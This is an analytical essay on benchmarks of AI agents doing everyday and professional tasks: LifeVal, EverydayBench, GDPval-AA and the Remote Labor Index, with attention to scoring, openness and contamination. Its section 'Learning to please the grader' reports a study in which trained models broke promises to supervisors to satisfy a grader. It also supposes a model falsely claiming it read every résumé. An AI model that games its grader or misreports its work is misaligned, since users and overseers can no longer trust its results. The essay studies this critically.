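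The team also found that four of the strongest configurations fell short of full marks on 57% of the parts, usually by a single point. Research errors caused about half of these shortfalls, and the most common was a claim that went further than the page cited for it. For instance, when a bookstore wanted sourced ideas for getting more newsletter subscribers, Opus 5.5 proposed rewards ranging from a shoutout to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the shoutout.

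A more worrying group of failures, about three in ten, involved needs the user hadn't stated. One user plans to buy a small cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out to holidaymakers, and first asks for a quick check of the market. The market hardly matters if local rules forbid short-term rental of a whole home. GPT-6 Sol, at maximum effort, said that the property must be legally eligible but did not look up the rules. The user could read an accurate report on prices and demand, buy the cabin, and only then discover that renting it out is illegal.

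The people who wrote the criteria counted the rules as part of the job. That seems right here, since anyone who knew the area would probably have brought up the rules before the prices. Another group might have been more lenient, because the user asked for a quick market check and got one.

In just over half of the failures to meet unstated needs, the model came across the missing point while working but left it out of its answer or put it where it was easy to miss. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol was collecting wage figures for software developers, which the user wanted as a stand-in for those of machine learning engineers. Its research showed that the official figures also include quality-assurance analysts and testers, but the table and summary it delivered don't mention this.

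An assistant can also handle an unstated need by asking about it, but neither LifeVal nor EverydayBench allows for this. HiL-Bench, from Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, tests whether agents notice missing information and ask a well-aimed question. Astra scores 65.3 on it, and Meta's Muse Wonder leads with 79.7.

### Setting the results beside LifeVal's

*EverydayBench* includes three of the OpenAI models on LifeVal's main chart. It also recalculates its pass rates with higher and lower passing thresholds, which helps in comparing the two tests.

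| Model | LifeVal average reward | EverydayBench tasks passed (85% bar) | With a 75% bar | With a 95% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.4% | 22.1% | 39.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol in EverydayBench) | 80.0% | 42.9% | 62.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.6% | 49.4% | 74.0% | 10.4% |

LifeVal gives partial credit and EverydayBench's pass rate gives none, so the two columns of headline scores in this table measure different things. This is the main reason the table does not show that an independent test contradicts OpenAI's results.

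In a side experiment, *EverydayBench* tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 of its tasks, once with only a search tool and once with full use of a computer. The model's average marks were 77.4% and 78.4%, close to GPT-5.6's average on LifeVal, but its pass rate was 32% both times. For this model, the scoring rule alone could account for the whole gap. The averages are slightly inflated because the lowest mark for a part is 1 out of 5, which counts as 20%. On a scale that started at zero, they would be about 72% and 73%.

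The scoring rule explains less of GPT-5.5's result. GPT-5.5 scored below 75% on 47 of the 77 tasks, so much of its work would have failed even with a lower bar. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, the pass rate on EverydayBench nearly doubled, and it rose a good deal at every bar in the table, while LifeVal's average rose by only about two and a half points. There seems to have been an improvement that showed up on EverydayBench but barely on LifeVal, which fits the suspicion that something in LifeVal is holding scores down near 80%.

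EverydayBench is weaker evidence on whether Astra is better than GPT-5.6. Astra passed five more tasks at the official threshold, which could easily be luck. It passed 13 more at a threshold of 80% and one fewer at 95%. Perhaps Astra produces fewer poor results without producing more excellent ones. But anyone who tries several thresholds is likely to find an impressive difference at one of them by chance.

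The tasks also differ. EverydayBench tasks include product comparisons, research and plans, with sources that graders check against live pages. LifeVal includes bookings and forms, which an agent completes on simulated websites. An agent that tends to overstate what a page says will lose marks throughout EverydayBench, but on LifeVal it might lose them only where the rubric covers the claim. Both tests still show the same weakness, as OpenAI also found that wrong information was the most persistent kind of failure on LifeVal.

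Personal context could make LifeVal either harder or easier than EverydayBench. LifeVal's agents have to search old conversations, which they do badly, but they also get a note of essential facts. An EverydayBench agent has no personal history to search, but it has to work out from a short request what the user would want to know. The Asheville task would be much easier if the agent had a note that the buyer was worried about local rental rules.

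The harness may also affect the results. The Stanford team ran these three models in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, whereas OpenAI ran LifeVal in environments built for its tasks. The team argues that the harness makes a substantial difference, and cites GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that passed 32% of tasks in Codex but between 13% and 22% in three other harnesses. That comparison is unfair, because Luna ran at high effort in Codex and at medium effort in the others. GPT-6 Sol passed 39% of tasks in Codex at high effort but only 29% at medium effort, which is less than the 32% it passed in the harness Qwen Code at medium effort. Luna's results in Goose and Qwen Code are better evidence, because it ran at medium effort in both and passed 22% of tasks in Goose and 13% in Qwen Code.

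OpenAI's main LifeVal chart uses xhigh effort, while the three models in the table ran at high effort on EverydayBench. This difference probably explains little, because GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse at xhigh than at high, although it passed 30% of tasks at low effort and 45% at maximum. LifeVal allows up to eight hours per attempt and EverydayBench allows 50 minutes for each of its two steps, but Astra needed only five and a half minutes on average.

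The table may also compare different versions of GPT-5.6. The model comes in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, which passed 43%, 30% and 32% of EverydayBench's tasks, but OpenAI's chart is labelled only "GPT-5.6". If OpenAI tested Sol, which scored highest on EverydayBench, the comparison in the table stands. If it tested another version, the gain from GPT-5.5 on EverydayBench would be closer to 10 points than 20.

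The scoring rule is almost certainly the largest of these causes, but nobody has measured the others separately. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the share of LifeVal attempts that scored at least 85%. For now, the two results are compatible, because Astra's work may well earn about four-fifths of the marks on average and still need fixing half the time.

### GDPval's tasks, run by someone else

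OpenAI has published 220 GDPval tasks, so other groups can run them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs them for a ranking called GDPval-AA. According to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, every model works in the same harness, as an agent that can run commands on a computer and browse the web. Judges then compare two models' deliverables for the same task without knowing which model made which.

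Human experts made the comparisons in OpenAI's original study, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a "judge panel" for GDPval-AA. This panel almost certainly consists of AI models, as does the panel for the company's other main test of office work.

Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of comparisons, and a lead of 266 points about 82%. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about ±26 points, so these three are effectively tied.

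As in OpenAI's original study, an Anthropic model came first. But GDPval-AA does not support OpenAI's description of Astra, at its launch in September, as state of the art in professional work. None of the 15 highest entries in the November ranking is an OpenAI model. Many of those entries are newer than Astra, but the fifteenth, Claude Opus 5, with a score of 1,730, came out in July, before Astra.

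The appearance of the work could be part of the reason, since GDPval's experts had already liked Claude's formatting. But there is some evidence that it isn't the only reason. AA-Briefcase, also from Artificial Analysis, sets tasks within business projects that last several weeks and marks part of the work against pass-or-fail criteria. On those criteria, Opus 5.5 scores 61.2% and Astra scores 52.0%, according to a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

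GDPval-AA can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's claim that its models had reached the level of human professionals by December 2025, because its ratings are relative to a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Artificial Analysis fixed at 1,600. The previous version of the ranking used the work of human professionals as its reference point, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Opus 5.5's rating of 1,866 now shows that it usually beats DeepSeek's model, which is of little help to a client deciding whether to hire an accountant.

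### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index still compares AI with people, using projects that freelancers had already completed. It was made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also made Humanity's Last Exam. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork supplied the material, and 240 projects passed the checks. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the work the freelancer delivered.

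Three human reviewers compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that succeed. Like GDPval's win-or-tie rate, it counts work that matches the professional's as well as work that beats it.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. The leading scores have since risen quickly.

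| Date | Best result | Best OpenAI result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, 2.5% | GPT-5, 1.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% | GPT-5.5, 6.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 21.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 20.8% |

In October, Opus 5.5 led Astra by one project, 51 to 50. (Scale says it scores models on 230 private projects and keeps ten for publication, but the percentages work out to whole projects only if the total is 240.) Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, then roughly doubled the record to about 99 projects.

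The rise reflects larger budgets and better equipment as well as better models. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they had $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a critic, which is another agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for improvement. These changes are reasonable, since a real business would also give its agents decent tools. But the 2.5% in 2025 and the 15.8% in July 2026 were measured under different conditions, and the older models might have done better with the newer equipment.

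OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons on GDPval, but the same model's best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Both tests measure whether the AI's work is as good as a professional's, so the scoring rule can't explain much of this gap, though it can explain much of the gap between LifeVal and EverydayBench.

The Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects did not fall as the human's working time rose. Project length therefore does not seem to explain the difference in results, even though the freelance projects average 29 hours and GDPval's tasks average seven. Models still cannot do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finish some long ones in minutes.

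The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval's occupations produce a lot of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while a large share of the Remote Labor Index is design, architecture, video, audio and 3D modelling. One client needs a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. Another wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and no client would have accepted it as finished.

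GDPval's 71% and the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% can both be accurate for their own tasks. The disagreement is over how far either figure applies to paid work in general. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out anything that requires talking to the client, so it is no better than GDPval as a sample of the economy, and arguably worse. It does show that "expert level" on GDPval's tasks did not extend to other work that people do on computers for money, so OpenAI's 2025 results were not a reliable guide to digital work in general.

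Results on both tests show fast progress, but its pace is hard to judge from a single percentage. Some of Fable 5.2's jump to 41.3%, and some of GPT-5.2's jump on GDPval, may have come from near misses becoming narrow successes.

They also agree that people should do the grading. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among its reviewers, but two reviewers who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. Agreement will be a much better test of the reviewers now that models succeed on a fifth or more of the projects.

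The Center for AI Safety also tried automated grading, but its model grader passed too many projects by newer models. The center had adjusted the grader until it matched human reviewers on four older models, which had a success rate of about 3%. The grader then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was a shapeless, untextured mass. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D file and look around, which models still do poorly.

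The grader ranked the models in nearly the right order, so this result is less of a problem for GDPval-AA, which is only a ranking, than for LifeVal. The error is probably much smaller in LifeVal, because a meal plan is far easier to inspect than a 3D bathroom. But OpenAI checked its LifeVal grader against people only on GPT-5.5's work, and a grader that is accurate on one model's work may overrate the next model's.

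In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on these tests improve. But they argue that high scores would not mean AI could take over a whole digital job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

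In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which had satisfied reviewers on two-fifths of the freelance projects only weeks earlier. The tasks are a narrow sample because they come from one research group, and its staff are hard to please because they know exactly what they want.

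## What follows when a developer builds, runs and reports its own test

Epoch AI's staff could judge Fable 5.2 and Astra because they had the tasks and the models' work. For LifeVal, people outside OpenAI have a paper, a few example tasks and some charts. OpenAI chose the tasks, built the simulated websites, trained the models, built the graders from one of those models and published the results. Readers therefore have to take several things on trust, some of which matter a good deal for interpreting the rise from 49.3% to 80.6%.

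### What an outsider can check

On 3 November, the day after the announcement, Yang noted that outsiders still lacked the full task set, the grading code, error margins and a reproducible leaderboard. Park looked for a separate release, found none, and concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the scores or compare other companies' models.

The LifeVal paper, dated 5 November, fills some of these gaps. It describes the graders, gives error margins for chance variation between attempts, and reports a small comparison with human marks. OpenAI counts the "novel dataset" among the paper's key contributions, but the paper doesn't mention releasing the tasks, the simulated websites or the grading code. All five models in the results are OpenAI's own.

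An outsider can check much of the arithmetic, such as the survey totals and the averages behind the main chart, but can't check any individual score. To decide whether a model deserved 93.1% for the kindergarten task, you would need the rubric, the parent's old conversations and the records of the simulated school. The grader is the easiest part to obtain, because OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort, and outside researchers have already run that model.

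OpenAI has been more open with some of its other tests.

| Test | What OpenAI has made public | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| LifeVal | Paper, charts and a few example tasks | Check the method and the arithmetic |
| GDPval | Prompts and reference files for 220 of 1,320 tasks, and an automated grading service | Run any model on the public tasks and grade the results |
| HealthBench | All 5,000 conversations, the rubrics and the grading code | Repeat the whole test, with a different grader if desired |
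| LifeSciBench | Method, reviewers' ratings and scores by type of task; release of the tasks unconfirmed | Check the method and compare the reported scores |
| MentalHealthBench | Paper, and a test that OpenAI calls "open" | Run it on other models, if "open" covers the conversations and rubrics |

Most of GDPval is also private, since Patwardhan and colleagues kept back 1,100 tasks. But Artificial Analysis could still build its own ranking from the public tasks, which nobody can do with LifeVal's examples.

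### Using a test to improve the models it measures

OpenAI says it has used LifeVal for a year to track and improve its models. Its *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends much the same routine to customers: specify what a great result looks like, measure against it, and improve by learning from the errors. This is sensible for a business, because a shop that tests an assistant on its own refund requests wants the assistant to get better at exactly those requests.

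LifeVal's score is meant to indicate how well a model handles errands for people whose tasks are not in the test. Improvement on the 169 tasks is evidence of this only if it carries over to other tasks, which depends on how OpenAI used the test. OpenAI may have trained models on these tasks or similar ones, or used the scores to choose between versions of a model.

Training on the tasks would do the most damage. A model could learn which kindergarten scores best under the rubric without getting any better at choosing kindergartens. But only a very large leak could explain the whole rise from GPT-5.2 to Astra. If Astra were no better than GPT-5.2 at new errands but earned full marks on every task it had trained on, it would need to have trained on about 104 of the 169 tasks to score 80.6%. Much smaller leaks could affect comparisons between recent models. If a model that averages 80% learned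 the answers to five tasks, its score would rise by about 0.6 points, which is Astra's lead over GPT-5.6.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained on the tasks, but its experiments provide some indirect evidence that it didn't. Scores fell substantially when OpenAI removed the note of essential details that comes with each task, which a model that had memorised the answers would hardly need. The same model met only a third of the criteria that depended on past conversations. Scores also levelled off near 80%, whereas memorisation would tend to push them towards 100%. This evidence is limited because OpenAI doesn't name the model in those experiments. A statement in the paper about what OpenAI kept out of training would have been stronger evidence.

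OpenAI is more forthcoming about training on similar tasks. It attributes the higher scores since GPT-5.2 to better training on computer use, browsers and connectors. That is mostly good news for users, but how good depends on how closely the training tasks resembled the test. Practice on a wide range of websites should help a model cope with a real school's enrolment page, whereas practice on LifeVal's own simulated airline may only teach it where that airline puts its baggage fees. Developers often train models on simulated sites like LifeVal's, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its models had trained on LifeVal's own.

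Tests and training material have become hard to tell apart. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a test in which an agent must rebuild a program it can run but not read. The company also recommends such tasks for training, because their many automatic checks can reward a model for partial progress.

OpenAI set out to collect 702 tasks and reports results on 169. It doesn't say whether it collected the other 533 or trained models on them. If it did both, the 169 would still be new to the models, as test tasks should be, but the training tasks would have come from the same pool of writers and probably used the same websites and style of rubric. A model might then learn what LifeVal's writers like to see in a meal plan, and its score would overstate how much it helps a family with different habits.

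At least some of the improvement is real, since OpenAI's models also now complete far more of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which OpenAI doesn't run. Better tools and larger budgets probably account for part of that, but models that have improved so much at paid computer work have probably also improved at least somewhat at tasks such as booking a flight.

Choosing between versions has a smaller and less obvious effect. Suppose OpenAI has ten candidate versions of a model that are equally good at errands in general. By chance, some will suit these 169 tasks better than others. If this typically moves a version's score by 0.6 points, which roughly fits the spread of scores assumed earlier, the highest-scoring of the ten will score about 0.9 points too high. Running the test again wouldn't remove the excess, because that version does suit these tasks slightly better. An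 error of 0.9 points hardly matters in a rise of 31, but it is larger than the gain from GPT-5.6 to Astra.

OpenAI says only that LifeVal helped it decide what to improve. It doesn't say whether it chose model versions by their LifeVal scores. If it did, the effect would probably be larger for later models. GPT-5.2 came out about a month after OpenAI's year of tracking began, so OpenAI had much less time to use LifeVal in developing it than in developing Astra.

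The dates in the paper complicate this account, partly in OpenAI's favour. The willingness-to-pay survey refers to 2025 as "last year", so OpenAI must have run it in 2026, after GPT-5.2's release. OpenAI says that the survey guided "further" task collection, which suggests that some tasks already existed and others came later. OpenAI may therefore never have tested the early models on some of the tasks during development. GPT-5.6, which graded all five models for the paper, came out only in July, so the published results are not a record of the scores that OpenAI saw month by month.

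If OpenAI published the date on which it received each task, outsiders could compare a model's average score on tasks written before its training ended with its average on tasks written afterwards. LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, dates its problems for this purpose. A large drop on the newer tasks would suggest that OpenAI had fitted its models to the test, and a small drop would be reassuring. OpenAI could publish the dates without revealing anything about the people who wrote the tasks.

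### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for work that a grader marks highly. The model may learn to do the job, or it may learn to predict what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, both kinds of model behave the same way.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduced a way to separate the two. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for safety problems. It used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained one copy of each snapshot on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences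 were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A snapshot from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, the snapshots also increasingly favored the grader over users and developers, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

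This is good evidence that such training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it doesn't show how Astra behaves on LifeVal. Astra is a much later model, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately studied o3 without the safety training that would normally follow. The effect may also not occur in every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect. One attempt on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume every model trained this way will become more sensitive to its grader.

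Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may pay attention to the user in ordinary chat but think about graders when a task resembles the environments it trained in. LifeVal's tasks resemble those environments. Thinking about graders would do no harm in many cases. For example, a model trying to guess the rubric for the nanny task will check the first-aid certificates, which the parent wants anyway.

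LifeVal's main grader can't see some things that the user cares about. According to the paper, it receives the request, the relevant personal context, the rubric, the final response, any files and a record of what changed in the simulated service. That list doesn't include the steps the model took. A model that read ten résumés out of forty and said it had read them all could earn full marks if the three candidates it chose met the criteria. LifeVal's second grader isn't designed to catch the false claim either, because it looks for models that break into the simulated websites.

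The decline in cheating that Cawley reported doesn't settle the matter, because a model that is good at predicting how a competent grader will score its work rarely needs to cheat.

### Which results the public sees

A developer that runs its own tests can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that the Arena let some companies test many variants and publish only the best score. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Still, as with the ten versions above, a developer that tries enough variants and reports only the best will publish a score that is too high, even when every measurement is honest.

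The same can happen with whole tests. A company may have several in-house measures of everyday usefulness, and if some rise over a year while others stay flat, the rising ones look better in an announcement. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had other measures it could have published instead of LifeVal. It does not report every test for every model, and it gave no GDPval result when it launched Astra. OpenAI could remove much of this doubt by committing in advance to publish a LifeVal score for each major model.

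Some of what OpenAI did publish is hard to explain as cherry-picking. Its main chart ends with a gain of 0.6 points for its flagship model, and in a caption that Park quotes, OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 performs about as well overall for roughly half the estimated cost.

GDPval's launch went further, because OpenAI published a ranking that a competitor led. Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark* reported this result to the executives OpenAI sells to. But we can infer little about LifeVal from that openness, because LifeVal doesn't include competitors' models.

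### Why a developer might keep tasks private

The usual argument for secrecy is contamination, which happens when a test's questions or answers end up in the data that models learn from. SWE-bench Verified, a public test made from real bugs in open-source software, shows the danger. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models the description of a bug, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for bugs from software outside the test. Some of the difference may come from the models' general familiarity with the software, but memory of the test is a natural explanation.

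How much contamination matters depends on the task. Vetto accepts that large models may have been trained on the source code of programs in the original ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026. But that doesn't mean a model can rebuild a program from memory after observing how it runs. Similarly, a model trained on one of GDPval's public prompts still has to produce the spreadsheet. Even so, those 220 prompts have been public for more than a year, so any outside ranking that uses them may include newer models that were unintentionally trained on them.

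Keeping LifeVal private avoids this and stops rivals from training on the tasks. It doesn't stop OpenAI, whose models are the only ones in the results, from training on them. Secrecy protects a test best when the tasks are held by an organization that doesn't train the models being tested.

Privacy is a better reason for OpenAI to withhold the histories. The task writers agreed to let OpenAI use their ChatGPT conversations for research, but not to publish them. Two years of conversations about someone's job, illness and street may identify them even with names removed. OpenAI would be wrong to release these histories, however useful they would be to other researchers.

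Much of the personal information in LifeVal comes from the task writers' notes rather than the conversation histories. OpenAI could release a sample of tasks with the notes, rubrics and simulated websites, but without any conversations. The personal details in the tasks are already invented, so the privacy risk would be much lower. Outsiders couldn't test whether a model can search someone's past conversations, but they would have most of the test.

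Another test has already made material about private life public. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a dataset and leaderboard open to anyone, with 5,348 grading criteria for the test's messy everyday records. Experts curated the material, so it may be less faithful to anyone's actual life than a real ChatGPT history, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for letting others check the results.

A developer also knows what its users ask for, and OpenAI has more than a billion users, but it made little use of this knowledge in choosing LifeVal's tasks. It started instead from public time diaries and a survey, arguing in the paper that usage data misses tasks that people haven't thought of giving to AI. An independent group could do the same, and could also get usage data by asking volunteers to export and share their ChatGPT histories.

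Such a group might lack money. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* calls the cost of paying experts to design tasks, write rubrics and grade the work prohibitive for anyone without OpenAI's resources. That claim was about GDPval, but LifeVal also needed trained writers, at least three rounds of review and working copies of websites. The Stanford team avoided most of this in EverydayBench by using the live web and only 77 tasks. A test on LifeVal's scale probably wouldn't exist without a large company's money, which is a reason to want OpenAI to keep making such tests and to let others check them.

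### How outsiders could check LifeVal

One remedy is a held-out set, a group of tasks that a developer can't see while it trains its models. The Remote Labor Index keeps nearly all its projects private, and Vetto reports results on 50 held-out programming tasks. It also matters who holds the tasks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that the company had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI responded by withholding some of the solutions from OpenAI. For LifeVal, an outside group could commission 50 new tasks from its own writers and send OpenAI only the scores. If Astra did about as well on these as on the original 169, that would remove most of the worry that it had been trained on the test.

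Outside graders would address a different worry, that GPT-5.6 grades related models too generously. Having people mark just a few hundred attempts from all five models, without knowing which model did the work, would be far more informative than OpenAI's check of 30 attempts by GPT-5.5.

An outside organisation could also run the whole test, though personal data makes this harder. Testing Claude on LifeVal in its present form would mean sending the writers' conversations to Anthropic's servers, and the writers may not have agreed to that. An assessor could avoid this by running models with downloadable weights on OpenAI's premises and giving Claude and Gemini a version of the tasks without the conversations. The results would need careful interpretation, because OpenAI used a model to find and help repair faulty tasks. If that model was one of its own, the tasks may still contain faults that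 affect only rivals' models.

OpenAI already has an arrangement that would suit this work. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine OpenAI's models. They work in a secure on-site environment, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and when they may publish. They assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring rather than usefulness, and safety should probably come first. But an assessor with that kind of access could search the training data for LifeVal's tasks and compare a sample of marks with the rubrics, without any conversation leaving the building. One pass through all 169 tasks would cost roughly $3,400 in computing, at OpenAI's estimate of about $20 per attempt for Astra at maximum effort.

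## From a score to time and money saved

Twenty dollars of computing is a good price for saving a parent an afternoon, unless the parent then has to repeat the whole search. To turn a score into a saving, you need to know how long the person would have taken alone, how long it takes to check the model's work, and how much time or money a mistake would waste. When OpenAI did part of this calculation for GDPval in 2025, most of the model's apparent speed advantage disappeared.

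### GDPval's estimate of savings

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to produce a GDPval deliverable. Professionals needed 404 minutes on average, so the model was about 90 times as fast. But this comparison assumes that people can use everything the model produces, and graders usually preferred the professional's version.

Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also considered a more cautious way of working. A professional gives the task to the model once and reviews the result. If it isn't good enough, the professional does the task from scratch. On average this takes

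expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

For the review time, OpenAI used the time that graders spent on a task when they first saw it, which was 109 minutes on average. The win rate stands in for the chance that the professional accepts the work. For GPT-5 it was 39%, so the calculation is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This saves 44 of 404 minutes, so a professional with GPT-5 is only 1.12 times as fast as one without it. The cost per task falls from $361 to about $307. Nearly all of the $307 pays for the professional's time, since GPT-5 costs less than a dollar per task.

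The model saves time only if

win rate × human time > model time + review time

With GPT-5's figures, the win rate has to be above 28%. Three of the four models in the analysis exceeded this, one of them barely.

| Model | Win rate | Speed with no review | Speed with one try | Speed with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
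| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models, but it would have slowed professionals down because they would have spent nearly two hours on each review and rejected the work seven times out of eight.

The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the savings, because a professional would improve the instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. But it could also overstate them, since a model that fails at a task once may be unable to do it. If a professional allows GPT-5 two attempts and the attempts are independent, the expected time is 333 minutes. If GPT-5 instead always succeeds on 39% of tasks and always fails on the rest, the second attempt never helps and the expected time is 429 minutes, which is longer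 than the professional would take alone.

The single-try estimate has problems too. GPT-5's win rate was highest on tasks that take people less than two hours and fell as tasks got longer, so the model tended to fail on the tasks where a success would save the most time. Multiplying an average win rate by an average working time therefore makes the saving look larger than it is. But the formula also leaves out the time people spend checking their own work or a colleague's, which makes the saving look smaller. The average of 404 minutes is uncertain as well, because the paper also gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise the result from 1.12 to about 1.24.

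All four models are old now. If we put GPT-5.2's score of about 71% into the formula and leave everything else unchanged, the professional works about 1.75 times as fast. Even a model that always won would make them only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. A larger speedup would require reviewing less, and whether that is wise depends on how bad the failures are.

### How bad the failures are

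The formula counts every deliverable that loses to the professional's as useless. To find out how bad these were, OpenAI asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", for work that someone could use although the professional's was better. In 23% of ratings, the expert disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's version was better. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The "catastrophic" ones, about 3% of all ratings, were for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. Patwardhan and colleagues' examples are insulting a customer, making a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud.

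The 3% is a share of GPT-5's losing deliverables, which makes it about 1.8% of all its deliverables, or one in 55.

These ratings change the estimated savings in both directions. A professional who accepts any usable work would accept about 82% of GPT-5's deliverables, and the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes. The same model therefore saves 11% of the professional's time if the work has to match a professional's, and 54% if it only has to be usable, as is the case for many office documents.

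Catastrophic failures reduce the saving, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out what these cost. If reviewers caught nine out of ten, about one deliverable in 550 would still contain an uncaught failure. At an average of $30,000 of damage each, these would cancel the whole saving of $54 per task. A wrong diagnosis could easily do that much harm, though a bad slide deck rarely will.

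An average reward doesn't show this difference either. Yang gives a score of 90.4% for LifeVal's meal plan for a parent with diabetes. The lost points could be for a forgotten shopping list or for a breakfast that is dangerous with the parent's medication. A family would want to know which, and severity ratings like GDPval's would be a fairly easy way to show it.

### Checking a shortlist of nannies

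The formula also works for errands, though the inputs have to be guesses. Suppose 40 people apply for the nanny job and a parent needs six minutes for each résumé, or four hours in all. Writing the request to the agent takes five minutes. The agent's own working time doesn't count, because the parent can do something else. Checking the three candidates on the shortlist takes half an hour, and half of all shortlists turn out to be good enough, which is about the rate at which GPT-6 Astra passed EverydayBench's tasks. If the shortlist is no good, the parent starts again from the pile. The expected time is

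5 + 30 + 0.5 × 240 = 155 minutes

This saves 85 minutes. The agent would be worth trying even if only one shortlist in six were usable, because checking three names is much quicker than reading 40 résumés.

But a half-hour check covers only the names on the list, so it can reveal that a candidate smokes but not that the agent overlooked the best applicant. To rule that out, the parent would have to read the other 37 résumés, which is nearly the whole job. Reading ten of them as a spot check would take another hour and reduce the saving to 25 minutes.

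Then there are the mistakes that nobody notices in time. Subtracting their expected cost gives

net saving = 85 minutes − chance of an unnoticed error × cost of the error

If the agent misreads a reference, the parents might hire someone unsuitable, find out after a month, and need one of them to take two weeks (80 hours) off work while they look for a replacement. A chance of just under 2% of this happening would wipe out the saving. Only the risk the agent adds should count, because a tired parent on the thirtieth résumé also misreads things, perhaps more often than the agent. But nobody has measured either rate for a task like this.

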